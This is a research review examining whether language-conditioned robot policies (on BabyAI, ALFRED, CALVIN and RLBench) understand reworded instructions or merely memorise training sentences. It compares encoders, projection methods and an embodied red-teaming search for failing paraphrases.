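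Hill and colleagues kept BERT frozen because reinforcement learning takes a very large number of updates, and they expected that adjusting BERT during training would overfit it to the templates. VLA developers often fine-tune the pretrained model instead, continuing its training on robot data. The loss still depends only on the instructions in those data, but now the weights that place "hob" near "stove" can change too. An update that improves the response to "turn on the stove" could damage the connection with "hob", and nothing in the loss prevents this. The model might also keep the connection internally while its actions come to depend on something else.

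Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found examples of both outcomes, though these concern the ability to find a named object, not synonyms. They moved objects from their positions in the training data and observed where the robot arm went. Three of their six VLAs, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, start from the same vision-language model, PaliGemma. When they moved a wine bottle, PaliGemma's attention, the internal weighting that links words with regions of the image, followed the bottle to its new place. In π0 and π0-FAST, attention no longer followed the bottle, and this ability had already weakened before any fine-tuning on LIBERO.

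In π0.5, attention did follow the bottle. But in 200 trials across five tasks, the arm reached the moved object only 42 times, and usually went to where the requested object had been in training. The researchers then blocked particular connections inside the model and counted successful reaches more strictly. By this count, the unmodified policy had 29 successes. Preventing the image regions from drawing on the instruction reduced the count to 0, while preventing the part that produces actions from drawing on the instruction directly raised it to 64. The policy had therefore kept and used some ability to find the object, but a direct link from the instruction to a familiar place often overrode it.

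With the objects back in their usual places, blocking the direct link made almost no difference, and the arm reached the right object in 199 of 200 trials. In training, an object's name predicted both what to look for and where to reach. A policy could use either, and the training loss did not favor the one that would still work after someone moved the object.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) provides further evidence that information can survive inside a VLA without controlling its behaviour. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, identified the prompt's category with over 99% accuracy, even though the policies' behaviour mostly didn't change with the prompt. This doesn't establish that the models kept their knowledge of synonyms, because telling categories of prompt apart is much easier than recognising that two sentences mean the same thing.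 But even if a probe did find such knowledge, that wouldn't be enough to show that the robot acts on it.

### Replacing the sentence with a label

If a policy needs its instruction only to tell tasks apart, a one-hot code should work equally well on the training tasks. *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning* (2020) lists such codes, alongside pictures of the goal, as common ways to specify tasks in earlier work. Several studies have compared these codes, or similar labels, with real sentences.

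| Study | What it measured | With sentences | With task labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | success on 21 training tasks, real robots | 40% | 42% |
| Silva and colleagues, imitation | success on 10 training tasks, simulation | 66% | 58.9% |
| Silva and colleagues, reinforcement learning | success on the same 10 tasks | 38.1% | 36.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | forward transfer on 10 LIBERO-Long tasks | 0.48 | 0.50 |

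Liu and colleagues used BERT to encode both the task sentences and labels such as "Task 5", and they also encoded the sentences with CLIP and GPT-2. They measured forward transfer, which is the success rate on each newly learned task, averaged over checkpoints during training. CLIP scored 0.52 and GPT-2 scored 0.46, and the differences among the four encodings were not statistically significant.

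Apart from the imitation result in Silva and colleagues' study, the differences are at most about two points. In that result, the advantage of sentences over labels depended on the encoder. With BERT, the policy completed 41.9% of the training tasks, compared with 58.9% with labels. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, the design of the rest of the network mattered far more than the choice between sentences and labels. A standard network reached 0% with sentences and 8% with labels.

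If a policy given one-hot labels and a policy given sentences scored equally, this would show that a label contains all the information about the instruction that a policy needs for the training tasks. It would not show that the second policy treats sentences as labels. A one-hot label already specifies the task unambiguously, so understanding English perfectly would give a policy no advantage in knowing what to do. A policy that understood the sentences and one that had memorised them would both be expected to tie with the label-based policy. All of these policies might still fail often because they can't grip a bottle properly. Based on their own comparison, Jang and colleagues think that control of the arm limited their policy more than the sentence embeddings did.

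A higher score with sentences than with one-hot codes would also be hard to interpret. Two pushing tasks may have similar sentences, so practice on one could improve the other. This is harder with one-hot codes because they are all equally different from each other. The improvement would be a benefit of language, but it wouldn't mean that the policy could handle a paraphrase.

Another problem with Liu and colleagues' result is that "Task 5" may have worked as well as a sentence simply because the policy hardly needed either. According to *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), eight of the nine scenes in LIBERO-Long contain exactly one task, so the policy can largely tell what to do from the image. *LangForce* reports 86% success on LIBERO-Long for a model that received no instructions, compared with 92% for one that did. Repeating the comparison on LIBERO-Goal would rule out this explanation,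 but a tie would still not show whether the policy understood the sentences or had memorised them.

The difference between sentences and labels is clearer on new tasks. In Silva and colleagues' imitation experiment, the policy with GloVe vectors completed the ball-pushing task in 70% of trials, and the one with one-hot codes completed it in 14%. Both completed a new coffee-button task every time, but that perfect score is weak evidence of understanding, because the researchers found that the label-based policies treated every new task as pressing a button.

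### The reply from pretraining

The main reply to the underdetermination argument is that training doesn't choose among the possible functions at random. A pretrained encoder already places many sentences with the same meaning close together, so a policy can respond alike to "turn on the stove" and "switch on the cooker" without having to learn that they match. To respond differently, it would have to undo some of what the encoder learned from text. On this view, training on narrow instructions only has to connect the encoder's knowledge of language to the robot's movements, and one sentence per task could be enough.

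Hill and colleagues' results support this reply. Their agent learned only from templates, but it followed human-typed instructions at rates well above chance, and about as well as people who were new to controlling the simulator. The typed instructions for the object-finding task used 557 distinct words, compared with 82 in the templates. But the encoder was frozen, so we can't tell from these results how much of this ability would have survived fine-tuning. Pretraining also doesn't always help. Silva and colleagues' BERT policy never succeeded at the ball-pushing task, while their policy using simpler GloVe vectors usually succeeded.

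If this reply is right, policies with pretrained and untrained encoders should perform similarly on the training wording, but those with pretrained encoders should do much better on paraphrases. Success on a paraphrase should depend more on whether it is an ordinary way to express the request than on how many words it shares with the training sentence. For example, if the test is whether the robot turns on the stove, "switch on the cooker" should work better than "put the bowl on the stove" with one word changed. Methods that protect pretrained knowledge during robot training should also improve the response to paraphrases, even without new wordings in the data.

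One could test the reply more directly by asking the original vision-language model, in text, whether "put the hob on" and "turn on the stove" request the same thing, then giving both instructions to a robot policy built from that model. If the model answers correctly but the policy turns on the stove only when given the sentence it was trained on, the encoder's prior knowledge was not enough to produce a policy that follows the meaning.

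## What happens when people instruct agents trained on BabyAI and ALFRED?

In 2020, three groups of researchers trained agents on instructions generated from templates or a grammar, then tested them on instructions written by people. Their results are early evidence on whether a pretrained text encoder lets an agent trained on a few fixed wordings follow ordinary requests. Agents trained on ALFRED's own instructions learned from human wording from the start. However, the first ones completed too few tasks to reveal much about language, and several later ones reduce each sentence to a few labels.

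### Human instructions in BabyAI

For *Unnatural Language Processing* (2020), Marzoev, Madden and colleagues collected about 5,000 human instructions for BabyAI. They showed crowd workers videos of an agent carrying out tasks from BabyAI's SynthLoc level and asked for an instruction that would make a robot do the same. The workers did not see the original commands, which were generated from a grammar. When the original command was "put a yellow box next to a gray door", one worker wrote "drive around and put the yellow block beside the top door".

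That sentence departs from the grammar in several ways. "Block" and "beside" replace words with nearly the same meaning. "Drive around" describes the movement without changing the goal. "The top door" identifies a door by its position in the picture, which the grammar can't do because all its locations are relative to the agent.

The standard BabyAI agent, which had learned by imitating a million demonstrations with grammar instructions, completed 56% of tasks when given the human instructions. The researchers then tried three changes: giving the agent BERT's representations of the words, training it further on 2,048 examples with human wording, and translating each human instruction into the grammar, which they call projection.

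| Agent | Success on human instructions |
|---|---|
| Standard agent | 56% |
| Standard agent, fine-tuned on human examples | 59% |
| Agent with BERT | 54% |
| Agent with BERT, fine-tuned on human examples | 53% |
| Standard agent with projection, comparing whole sentences | 59% |
| Standard agent with projection, also comparing noun phrases | 63% |

It is hard to know how much of the 44% failure rate is due to the wording. Marzoev and colleagues don't report how often the same agent succeeded with the grammar's own instructions. They also don't report a baseline for an agent that ignores its instruction, which would sometimes reach the right door by accident. Some workers may also have described a video in a way that didn't match the original goal, and an agent that followed such an instruction perfectly would still count as failing.

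### Translating the request instead of retraining the agent

Projection leaves the agent unchanged and replaces the sentence. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. BERT turns the human instruction into an embedding, the average of its representations of the individual words.
2. BERT does the same for every sentence that the grammar can generate.
3. A program picks the grammar sentence with the closest embedding. The distance between two embeddings is one minus the cosine of the angle between them.
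4. The agent receives the grammar sentence and acts on it as usual.

If *P*(*c*) is the grammar sentence closest to the human instruction *c*, the agent's action is π(*o*, *P*(*c*)) instead of π(*o*, *c*).

This BabyAI task has about 40,000 possible sentences, so the researchers match a request to one of them in stages instead of comparing it with them all. Given "I want the dark blue crate adjacent to the opening", the program first compares the request with unfinished patterns such as "put the … next to …". It then picks out the noun phrases "the dark blue crate" and "the opening" and finds the closest phrase in the grammar for each. It discards patterns with the wrong number of objects. A good result would be "put the blue box next to the door".

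Whole-sentence embeddings sometimes failed to capture which colour belonged to which object, so they might not distinguish a request for a yellow door and a red ball from one for a red door and a yellow ball. The final version therefore adds the distances between matching noun phrases, weighted by 0.1, to the distance between the sentences. This addition accounts for the rise from 59% to 63%.

Projection doesn't teach the agent anything about seeing, planning or moving, so the net gain of seven points over the standard agent must come from tasks the agent could already do but did not carry out when someone asked for them in unfamiliar words. In those tasks, the standard agent failed to match the request to a command it knew.

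Success was 54% when BERT supplied the agent's word representations, and up to 63% when BERT instead helped project each instruction onto a grammar sentence for the standard agent. BERT's representations therefore contained useful information about which sentences mean the same thing, but an agent trained only on grammar sentences didn't learn to use it. Marzoev and colleagues think that the agent overfitted to the few word embeddings it encountered in training. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of how BERT was used, since projection also relies on the grammar and on a separate program for finding noun phrases. The results are also reported without error margins, so the gaps of two or three points could be due to chance.

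The researchers also tested projection on database questions, where the system turns a sentence into a formal query and has no environment to navigate. A standard model trained on synthetic questions got 19% of human questions right, averaged over eight subject areas. Adding BERT to the model raised this to 35%, and projection reached 37%. So adding BERT to a model trained on synthetic sentences can help a lot, even though it didn't in BabyAI.

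The share of the drop in success that projection recovered depends on the agent's success rate with grammar instructions, which is missing. If that rate is 95%, human wording lowered success by 39 percentage points and projection recovered 7 of them. If it is 75%, projection recovered 7 of 19. The remaining failures could come from poor matches, faulty human instructions or tasks the agent can't do under any wording.

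Projection also leaves the agent as dependent on task identifiers as before. A separate program now maps the sentence to a known command, which is the function *k* of the previous section. This works only if the grammar contains a sentence with the right meaning. It has none for "the top door", so the nearest match will drop "top", the only word that identifies which door to use.

### Synonyms, typing errors and free-form requests

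Hill and colleagues tested the same agents on both template and human wording, which the BabyAI study did not do. They used two kinds of task in their simulated room.

In the finding task, the room contains two objects and the agent has to lift the one named in an instruction such as "Find a flag". There are 80 possible names, and lifting an object at random succeeds half the time. In separate tests, the researchers replaced the name with a synonym and used descriptions from 40 annotators, who had each entered a room with a single object and typed what they found. Some descriptions matched the training instruction exactly, while others named the wrong thing.

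In the putting task, the agent must place one of three movable objects on a bed or a tray, so a random placement succeeds one time in six. The researchers replaced the object's name, the destination's name, or both. For free-form instructions, they coloured the object red and the destination white, and asked people to request the placement without mentioning the colours. The resulting instructions used 180 distinct words, compared with 19 in the templates.

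The table gives success rates for several text encoders. BERT splits words into common fragments called word pieces, so a misspelled word still shares fragments with the correct one. The last three encoders start from a frozen BERT.

| Text encoder | Finding: template | Finding: synonym | Finding: human | Putting: template | Putting: both nouns replaced | Putting: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
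| Random action, for comparison | 50% | 50% | 50% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Fixed random vectors | 86% | 49% | 48% | 99% | 15% | 39% |
| Whole words, learned from scratch | 91% | 58% | 61% | 99% | 3% | 36% |
| Word pieces, learned from scratch | 89% | 57% | 66% | 98% | 10% | 42% |
| The same, with typing errors in training | 86% | 64% | 69% | 97% | 13% | 56% |
| Pretrained vectors for single word pieces | 89% | 62% | 64% | 99% | 36% | 55% |
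| BERT, averaged over the sentence | 93% | 77% | 76% | 99% | 57% | 49% |
| BERT with an added layer linking words and image | 88% | 68% | 67% | 99% | 47% | 43% |
| The same, with typing errors in training | 89% | 74% | 73% | 98% | 70% | 70% |

The agent with fixed random vectors found the right object 86% of the time with template instructions, but with synonyms it did no better than lifting an object at random. This is almost exactly what the argument about labels predicts, because random vectors make "banner" no more similar to "flag" than "pillow" is.

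An agent using averaged BERT embeddings did much better on the same test. It scored 43 points above the random floor with template wording and 27 points above it with synonyms, while the agent that learned whole words from scratch fell from 41 points above the floor to 8. The difference was greater when both nouns changed in the putting task, where the BERT agent scored 57% and the agent trained from scratch scored 3%. Random placements score well above 3%, so the agent trained from scratch must often have failed to place anything, or have consistently chosen the wrong object or destination.

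Some replacements weren't good synonyms. One changed "Put a mug on the tray" to "Put a cup on the box". Most people could work out what "box" meant because the only alternative was a bed, but few would call a tray a box. For the averaged BERT agent, replacing only the object's name gave 94%, while replacing only the destination's name gave 74%.

The agents without pretraining handled human wording better than double synonyms, probably because people often used one or both of the words from the template. For example, "Place the mug in a container" keeps "mug". The averaged BERT agent did worse with human wording, succeeding 49% of the time compared with 57% for double synonyms. Misspellings such as "atub", "toyvehicle" and "tthe bed" may be part of the reason.

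To prepare agents for typos, the researchers changed about one character in a hundred to a neighbouring key during training. This raised the most elaborate BERT agent's score on human putting instructions from 43% to 70%. The score of an agent with no pretraining rose from 42% to 56%, better than averaged BERT, but it was still only 13% when both nouns changed. A score on free-form human instructions can therefore improve a lot without the agent handling synonyms any better.

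Training with typing errors also raised the elaborate BERT agent's score on correctly spelled synonyms from 47% to 70%. Hill and colleagues suggest that the noise reduced overfitting to the template language in the layer they had added on top of BERT. If so, even a frozen encoder doesn't fully protect an agent from narrow wording, because the layers above it still learn from the templates.

To estimate a ceiling on performance, the researchers had five people new to the simulator carry out the human instructions over twenty episodes. They succeeded 75% of the time at finding and 69% at putting, about the same as the best agents. They failed mostly because instructions were ambiguous, such as "Put a toy on the bed" when every object could be a toy, or because objects were hard to recognise. Poor language understanding therefore can't explain all of the best agent's drop from 98% to 70% in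 the putting task. But the human sample is small, and the agent and the people may have failed on different instructions.

These agents needed to learn very little about verbs. Every template in the finding task begins with "Find", and every template in the putting task begins with "Put", so an agent trained on one task can ignore the verb and still follow instructions that use "drop", "move" or "keep" reasonably well. An agent trained on both tasks scored 66% on human putting instructions, compared with 70% for one trained only on putting, but it had only two verbs to tell apart.

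### The same agents with templated and human goals

ALFWorld's tasks require the agent to distinguish more actions. Shridhar and colleagues built an agent for it called BUTLER, which learns in the text games, where it reads a description of a room and writes commands such as "put mug 1 on desk 2". In the visual simulator, an object detector produces the descriptions and a route planner carries out the commands. BUTLER uses frozen word vectors from a version of BERT, but it learns the rest of its language processing from templated goals.

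The researchers trained one agent on all six task types and a specialist on each type, then tested them all in the visual simulator with both kinds of goal.

| Agent | Familiar rooms: templated | Familiar rooms: human | New rooms: templated | New rooms: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for all six types | 19% | 8% | 10% | 3% |
| Pick and place | 30% | 20% | 24% | 10% |
| Examine in light | 10% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
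| Clean and place | 32% | 18% | 22% | 22% |
| Heat and place | 17% | 8% | 16% | 5% |
| Cool and place | 5% | 7% | 19% | 17% |
| Pick two and place | 15% | 6% | 8% | 0% |

With human goals, the general agent succeeded less than half as often in familiar rooms and about a third as often in new ones. Shridhar and colleagues were still surprised that BUTLER completed as many human goals as it did, and they describe tasks like pick and place as "quite generalizable to human language". That description seems generous, since the agent fell from 24% to 10% in new rooms, but the agent clearly did more than recognise exact sentences.

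Averaged across the six types, the specialists' success rate fell less, from 18% to 10% in familiar rooms and from 15% to 9% in new ones. One likely reason is that a specialist doesn't need to read the verb. An agent trained only to cool things will cool whatever the goal names, so it doesn't need to know the word "chill". It still has to identify the object and the destination, and when someone writes "refrigerator" it has to write a command containing "fridge". The general agent also has to work out from an unfamiliar verb which of the six tasks to do.

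This explanation is tentative because the numbers are small. The test set had 140 tasks in familiar rooms and 134 in new ones, and the scores are averages over three runs. The general agent's 3% in new rooms is about four tasks per run. The improvement from 5% to 7% in cooling is half a task.

Even with templated goals, the general agent often failed for reasons unrelated to wording. With perfect object detection and movement, its success rate rose to 37% in familiar rooms and 26% in new ones. In the text games, which have no vision or physics, it reached 40% and 35%. Testing the agent on human-written goals in the text games would have better separated the effect of the change in wording from the problems of seeing and moving.

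### Why ALFRED's first agents can't settle the question

This problem would have been severe in a rewording test of ALFRED's first agents. The best model that Shridhar and colleagues trained for the original benchmark completed 4.0% of test tasks in familiar rooms. In new rooms, no model completed more than 0.5%, or about eight of 1,529. If new wording had reduced that to four, the difference could easily have been chance. People given 100 of the instructions in new rooms completed 91% of them, so the instructions were clear enough.

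In familiar rooms, a basic model completed 2.1% of tasks with both the goal and the step-by-step instructions, 2.7% with only the steps, 0.1% with only the goal, and 0.2% with no language. It therefore seems to have relied on the steps and made little use of the sentence that stated the goal, but these differences come from very small numbers of completed tasks.

A second experiment avoided the low success rates by testing one step at a time. The researchers moved the agent along the recorded demonstration to a certain point, then had it attempt the next step by itself. The scores also account for how directly the agent completed the step.

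| Next step | Familiar rooms: no language | Familiar rooms: with language | New rooms: no language | New rooms: with language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to a place | 28% | 49% | 17% | 21% |
| Pick up an object | 22% | 32% | 9% | 20% |
| Heat an object | 87% | 85% | 86% | 88% |
| Switch something on or off | 90% | 97% | 4% | 54% |
| Average of all eight kinds of step | 59% | 67% | 30% | 45% |

The instructions made almost no difference to how well the agent heated objects. An agent that has just carried a potato to a microwave has only one sensible thing to do, and microwaves look similar in every kitchen. Language helped far more with navigating to the next location in familiar rooms, because the agent often can't tell from its current view where that is. A policy can therefore need its instruction for only some steps of a task.

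These experiments remove language instead of rewording it, so they can show that the words had some effect but not whether a paraphrase would have worked.

### Agents that fill in a form

Later ALFRED agents complete many more tasks, and some of the most successful do so by discarding most of the sentence. Min, Chaplot and colleagues (2021), in *FILM*, describe an agent that processes the goal as follows:

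1. A fine-tuned BERT model assigns the sentence to one of ALFRED's seven task types.
2. Four more BERT models identify the object to pick up, its final destination, whether to slice it, and any movable container involved, such as the cup in "Put a knife in a cup on the table".
3. A program takes a hand-written list of subtasks for that type and inserts these values.
4. The agent builds a map of the room, searches for each object on the list, and carries out the subtasks in order.

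"Put a heated apple on the counter" becomes a heating task with an apple, a counter, no slicing and no container. Following the list for heating tasks, the agent picks up the apple, puts it in the microwave, switches the microwave on and off, takes the apple out, and puts it on the counter. Min and colleagues wrote the lists for all seven task types in less than 20 minutes.

*DISCO* (2024) uses the same kind of language processing and notes that the task type and four values are ALFRED's internal parameters. The language module therefore uses a crowd worker's description to recover the parameters that produced the demonstration.

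Qian, He and colleagues (2026), in *ESCAPE*, adopt FILM's language module so that they can compare the rest of their agent fairly with earlier ones. They report the following success rates in new rooms:

| Agent | Goal sentence only | Goal and step-by-step instructions |
|---|---|---|
| FILM | 24.5% | 26.5% |
| DISCO | 54.7% | 56.5% |
| ESCAPE | 56.0% | 60.8% |

Given only the goal sentence, ESCAPE completes more than twice as many tasks as FILM. Its method of reading the sentence is no better, so the improvement must come from the rest of the agent. In a separate validation test in new rooms, removing the part of ESCAPE that retrieves and updates its memory of the room cut success from 61.3% to 27.2%.

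ESCAPE normally needs the right task type and values to succeed, so these figures imply that the language module gets them right for at least about 56% of the goals. FILM used the same method but completed only 24.5% of the tasks, so it probably failed on around 32% of the tasks even though the module had interpreted the goal correctly. An agent's overall success rate can therefore be a very poor measure of how well it understands instructions.

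The success of this method shows that an agent can complete ALFRED's tasks using little of the information in an instruction. Shridhar and colleagues list 58 kinds of object and 26 kinds of destination, so the language models choose from roughly a hundred options. Qian and colleagues explain that a request for a cooked potato slice on the counter counts as complete when any cooked potato slice is on any counter. If a person specifies the counter by the window, the agent can ignore the window and still succeed.

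The language module has still learned something that a template-trained agent has not. It must recover the right values from new human sentences at test time, which a lookup table of exact wordings couldn't do. But ALFRED's training set gives it 21,023 human directives for these particular tasks, labeled with the correct type and values. Its success doesn't show how well it would work with only one wording per task to learn from, or with people who describe chores very differently from ALFRED's crowd workers.

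One could test this without running the simulator by giving the module reworded goals and counting how often each value changes. This would separate mistakes about language from failures to find or pick up an object, but it would still cover only the seven types of task. If someone asked the agent to check whether the oven was on, the first classifier would have to assign the request to one of those seven types, and the agent would then attempt that task.

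## How do CALVIN and RLBench policies respond to reworded instructions?

CALVIN's official test uses sentences that don't occur in its training data, and the best policies now carry out nearly all of them, which they couldn't do if they only recognized exact training sentences. But when researchers gave strong CALVIN policies more varied wordings written by a language model, success on a single instruction fell by 17 to 37 percentage points. On RLBench, rewording cut one policy's success rate from 79% to 3%. Some of the new instructions asked for something other than the task being scored, so these figures overstate the effect of rewording, but those instructions probably don't account for the whole drop.

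### Success on held-out sentences

In CALVIN's main test, the robot receives a chain of five instructions, each only after it completes the previous one. The score is the average number of instructions completed per chain, over 1,000 chains. The arm returns to a neutral position before each chain so its location doesn't reveal the first task.

This reset seems to matter. In a simpler test by Mees and colleagues, the arm starts where a demonstration of the task began. Their baseline policy with two cameras completed 51.8% of tasks in that test, but only 34.4% of the first instructions in the chains. A gripper that starts beside the drawer handle is a strong hint about the task, though the mix of tasks also differs between the tests, so starting position may not explain the whole gap. From the neutral position, the robot could move the drawer or the sliding door, or operate either of two lights,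 so a policy that ignored its instruction would usually do the wrong task.

The same baseline completed all five instructions in fewer than 0.1% of chains. Newer policies do far better. *FLOWER* (2025) reports scores equivalent to 4.67 instructions out of five after training in all four of CALVIN's environments, and 4.53 after training in three and testing in the fourth. *GreenWAM* (2026) reports 4.64 in the second setting, which is harder. A policy with the same chance of success on every instruction would need a success rate of about 97.5% on each to reach that score. According to *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), recent policies are approaching saturation in the harder setting.

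However, the held-out sentences are often close to the ones in training. The test instruction "pull the handle to open the drawer" resembles "grasp the handle of the drawer and open it", one of CALVIN's crowd-sourced examples, and "push the sliding door to the left side" resembles "slide the door to the left". A policy that only divided the embedding space into broad regions could therefore succeed on the held-out sentences too.

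A near-perfect score can also depend on familiar conditions unrelated to language. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026), the X-VLA policy completed 4.17 instructions per chain originally, but only 3.14 when the researchers resampled the test poses.

### Fifty rewordings per task

Wu, Jing and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing Large-Scale Video Generative Pre-training for Visual Robot Manipulation*, tested CALVIN policies on a much wider range of instructions. They used GPT-4 to write 50 synonymous instructions for each of the 34 tasks, 1,700 in total, and sampled from these at random during the test. Their own policy, GR-1, first learns to predict future frames in 800,000 short video clips with written descriptions, then learns from CALVIN's demonstrations. Its text encoder, taken from the image-text model CLIP, stays frozen throughout training.

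They compared GR-1 with three other policies trained on CALVIN: HULC, which comes from CALVIN's developers; RT-1, which uses the design of the robot policy of that name; and MT-R3M, which uses image features pretrained on video. In *Vision-Language Foundation Models as Effective Robot Imitators*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of test on RoboFlamingo, which they built from a pretrained vision-language model. The two teams share members and report identical results for HULC and RT-1, so the second paper doesn't independently confirm them.

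| Policy | First instruction: official wording | First instruction: GPT-4 wording | Chain: official wording | Chain: GPT-4 wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR-1 | 94.9% | 76.4% | 4.21 | 2.17 |
| RoboFlamingo | 96.4% | 72.0% | 4.09 | 1.85 |
| HULC | 88.9% | 71.5% | 3.06 | 1.82 |
| RT-1 | 84.4% | 49.4% | 2.45 | 0.86 |
| MT-R3M | 75.2% | 51.2% | 2.08 | 0.92 |

Both columns for the first instruction use sentences that the policies never saw in training. Held-out sentences can therefore vary widely in difficulty, and a policy that does well on CALVIN's own may still do poorly on GPT-4's.

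When the instructions were reworded, GR-1's chain score fell by almost half, but its success on the first instruction fell by only about a fifth. An agent that succeeds on each instruction 76.4% of the time, independently of the others, would complete about 2.4 instructions per chain, which is close to the 2.17 that Wu and colleagues measured. Most of the fall in the chain score therefore comes from the same difficulty recurring at each step.

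A higher score under the official wording doesn't guarantee better handling of new wording. RoboFlamingo completed about one more instruction per chain than HULC under the official wording, but almost the same number when GPT-4 reworded the instructions. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because HULC uses a frozen sentence encoder, while RoboFlamingo takes individual words as input, so its representations of synonymous sentences may differ more. When they froze RoboFlamingo's word-embedding layer during training, its score under the new wording rose from 1.85 to 2.12. They don't report the frozen version's score under the official wording, so it is unclear how much of this gain is specific to paraphrases.

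RT-1 also uses a pretrained sentence encoder, yet it had the largest drop on the first instruction, at 35 points, so such an encoder isn't enough by itself. Wu and colleagues attribute GR-1's advantage to the varied language in its video descriptions and to its frozen text encoder. They trained versions of GR-1 without the video clips but don't report how those versions performed on the new instructions, so this explanation remains untested.

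GPT-4's rewordings also didn't always keep the original meaning. It reasonably reworded an instruction to rotate the red block as "Twist the red object to the right", but it changed "press the button to turn on the led light" to "press the switch to turn on the glowing LED". On CALVIN's desk, the button controls the LED and a separate switch controls a light bulb. The word "glowing" also implies that the LED is already on. A policy that followed the new wording exactly could therefore fail the task.

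### Searching for instructions that fail

Karnik and colleagues looked for such failures more deliberately. Their method, Embodied Red Teaming (ERT), has a model that can process images write instructions for a robot, then uses the robot's failures to guide the next set. The aim is to find instructions *c*₁…*c*_N that minimise

Σ *R*(π, *c*ᵢ) − Div(*c*₁…*c*_N)

where *R* is the policy's success on an instruction and Div measures how varied the set is. Every instruction must also be feasible for the robot in its current scene. The procedure works as follows:

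1. GPT-4o receives a picture of the scene and a short task name, such as "turn_off_light". It doesn't receive any of the benchmark's own sentences.
2. The prompt asks for instructions that describe the task correctly and resemble what people might say, but are hard for the robot to understand.
3. GPT-4o writes five sets of instructions, and a program keeps the most varied set, judged by CLIP embeddings.
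4. The robot attempts the task under each instruction, and the simulator checks whether it succeeded.
5. The failed instructions go into the next prompt as examples to imitate, and the process repeats.

The paper defines Div as an average distance between embeddings, but the printed formula averages their similarity. Maximising similarity would select the least varied set, so the formula is presumably a misprint.

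For CALVIN, the researchers generated ten instructions for each of 27 tasks, or 270 per round, and used up to three rounds of feedback. They left out seven tasks, such as stacking blocks and lifting a block out of the drawer. For RLBench, they generated three to six instructions for each of 18 tasks and used no feedback, because the first set was hard enough. They repeated the process with five random seeds. For comparison, they also had GPT-4o simply rephrase the benchmark's own instructions.

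The main policy tested, 3D-Diffuser, has about 200 million parameters and uses CLIP to encode instructions. With CALVIN's training instructions, it succeeded about 90% of the time (the paper gives both 90% and 92%). Its success rate fell to 66.9% with the rephrased instructions and 53% with those from ERT. On RLBench, its success rate fell from 79% to 3%.

Policies succeeded less often on ERT's instructions than on the rephrased ones even before feedback, and feedback lowered success further. Karnik and colleagues think a model given the original sentences stays closer to the training wording. ERT may also produce more bad instructions, since it starts from only a task name and a picture.

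Feedback also weights the score, by design, toward the kinds of sentence that have already caused failures, so the score doesn't estimate how often the robot would fail with ordinary users.

The researchers then gave GR-1 the same instructions, which came from a search guided by 3D-Diffuser's failures. GR-1's success also dropped substantially. Karnik and colleagues take this as a sign that such policies share a weakness in handling language. But every policy should fail on an instruction that asks for the wrong thing, so the result doesn't show whether the wording was difficult or faulty.

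A robot that doesn't recognise its instruction still moves, and this can do more harm than leaving the task undone. 3D-Diffuser knocked objects off the table in one episode when told to adjust the position of the arm's base without moving the arm, and in another when told to rotate a blue object by ten degrees and keep it in place. These are selected examples, without a reported rate.

### Did the failed instructions ask for the right task?

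For each CALVIN task, Karnik and colleagues list the instruction with the lowest success rate. The percentages are consistent with 95 or 96 trials per instruction, so a rate near zero is unlikely to be bad luck.

| Task | Instruction | Success | Does it ask for the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the blue block from the table | "Instruct the robotic arm to grip and lift the blue piece…" | 94.74% | Yes, though it is addressed to a third party |
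| Lift the red block from the table | "Grab the crimson cube and raise it" | 57.89% | Yes |
| Rotate the pink block left | "Swivel the pink item to face left" | 1.05% | Yes |
| Turn off the LED | "Find the light source and suppress its glow" | 9.47% | Probably, but the desk has two lights |
| Push a block into the drawer | "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully" | 7.29% | No |
| Turn off the light bulb | "…reach the button and press it to turn off the bulb" | 0% | No, because the button controls the LED |

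The policy handled new wording much better for some tasks than for others. For the six tasks that involve lifting a block, even the worst instructions succeeded between 41% and 95% of the time. For the six rotation tasks, the worst instructions succeeded at most about 5% of the time. Verbs such as "swivel", "spin" and "pivot" are ordinary ways to describe a rotation, so these failures are good evidence of a problem with paraphrases.

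If the task is to push a block into the drawer, a robot that follows the instruction to open the drawer and then stops will fail. Elsewhere in the paper, Karnik and colleagues discuss this instruction as an example for the "open drawer" task, where it would make sense.

Their printed lists contain other mistakes. One instruction for pushing a block into the drawer asks for a yellow ball, but CALVIN has only red, blue and pink blocks. Of ten instructions for turning on the light bulb, only one clearly tells the robot to flip the switch near it. Others mention a power cord, a pull chain or a remote control, none of which is on the desk. The researchers relied on the prompt and the picture to keep instructions feasible, but this didn't always work.

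Such mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole 37-point fall on CALVIN. If every instruction for the two light-bulb tasks and for pushing a block into the drawer were invalid, losing all success on those three of the 27 tasks would lower a 90% average by only 10 points. Faulty instructions for other tasks would make this number larger. The drop of about 25 points with rephrased instructions is probably a better estimate of the effect of wording, because GPT-4o started from valid sentences.

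### The handle and the drawer

In their most prominent example, Karnik and colleagues reword "open the drawer" as "Grip the handle gently and pull it towards yourself". 3D-Diffuser never succeeded with the reworded instruction.

This instruction doesn't mention a drawer or opening anything. CALVIN's sliding door also has a handle, and one of the crowd-sourced instructions begins with grasping it. A person looking at the desk could still work out what to do, because the door moves sideways and only the drawer comes out when pulled. The instruction can therefore count as a paraphrase in this scene, but understanding it takes some reasoning about how the furniture works.

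The instruction also describes a movement without giving a distance. CALVIN counts the drawer as open only after it has moved at least 10 centimetres, so a robot that gripped the right handle and pulled the drawer out five centimetres would have followed the instruction but failed the test.

ERT also produced "Locate the handle, grab it, and pull the drawer towards yourself", which keeps the unusual phrase "towards yourself" but names the drawer. If the robot succeeded with this version, the missing noun would be the likely cause of the failure, but if it failed with both, the noun's absence alone couldn't explain it.

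Karnik and colleagues instead suggest that the human perspective in "towards yourself" and the adverb "gently" confused the robot. Adverbs can't be much of an obstacle in general, because the robot succeeded in 64.58% of trials when told to pick up the pink block "gently", the worst result for that task. They also blame multi-step instructions, which they say CALVIN lacks, but CALVIN's crowd-sourced sentences include "grasp the door handle, then slide the door to the left".

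### Did templates cause the larger fall on RLBench?

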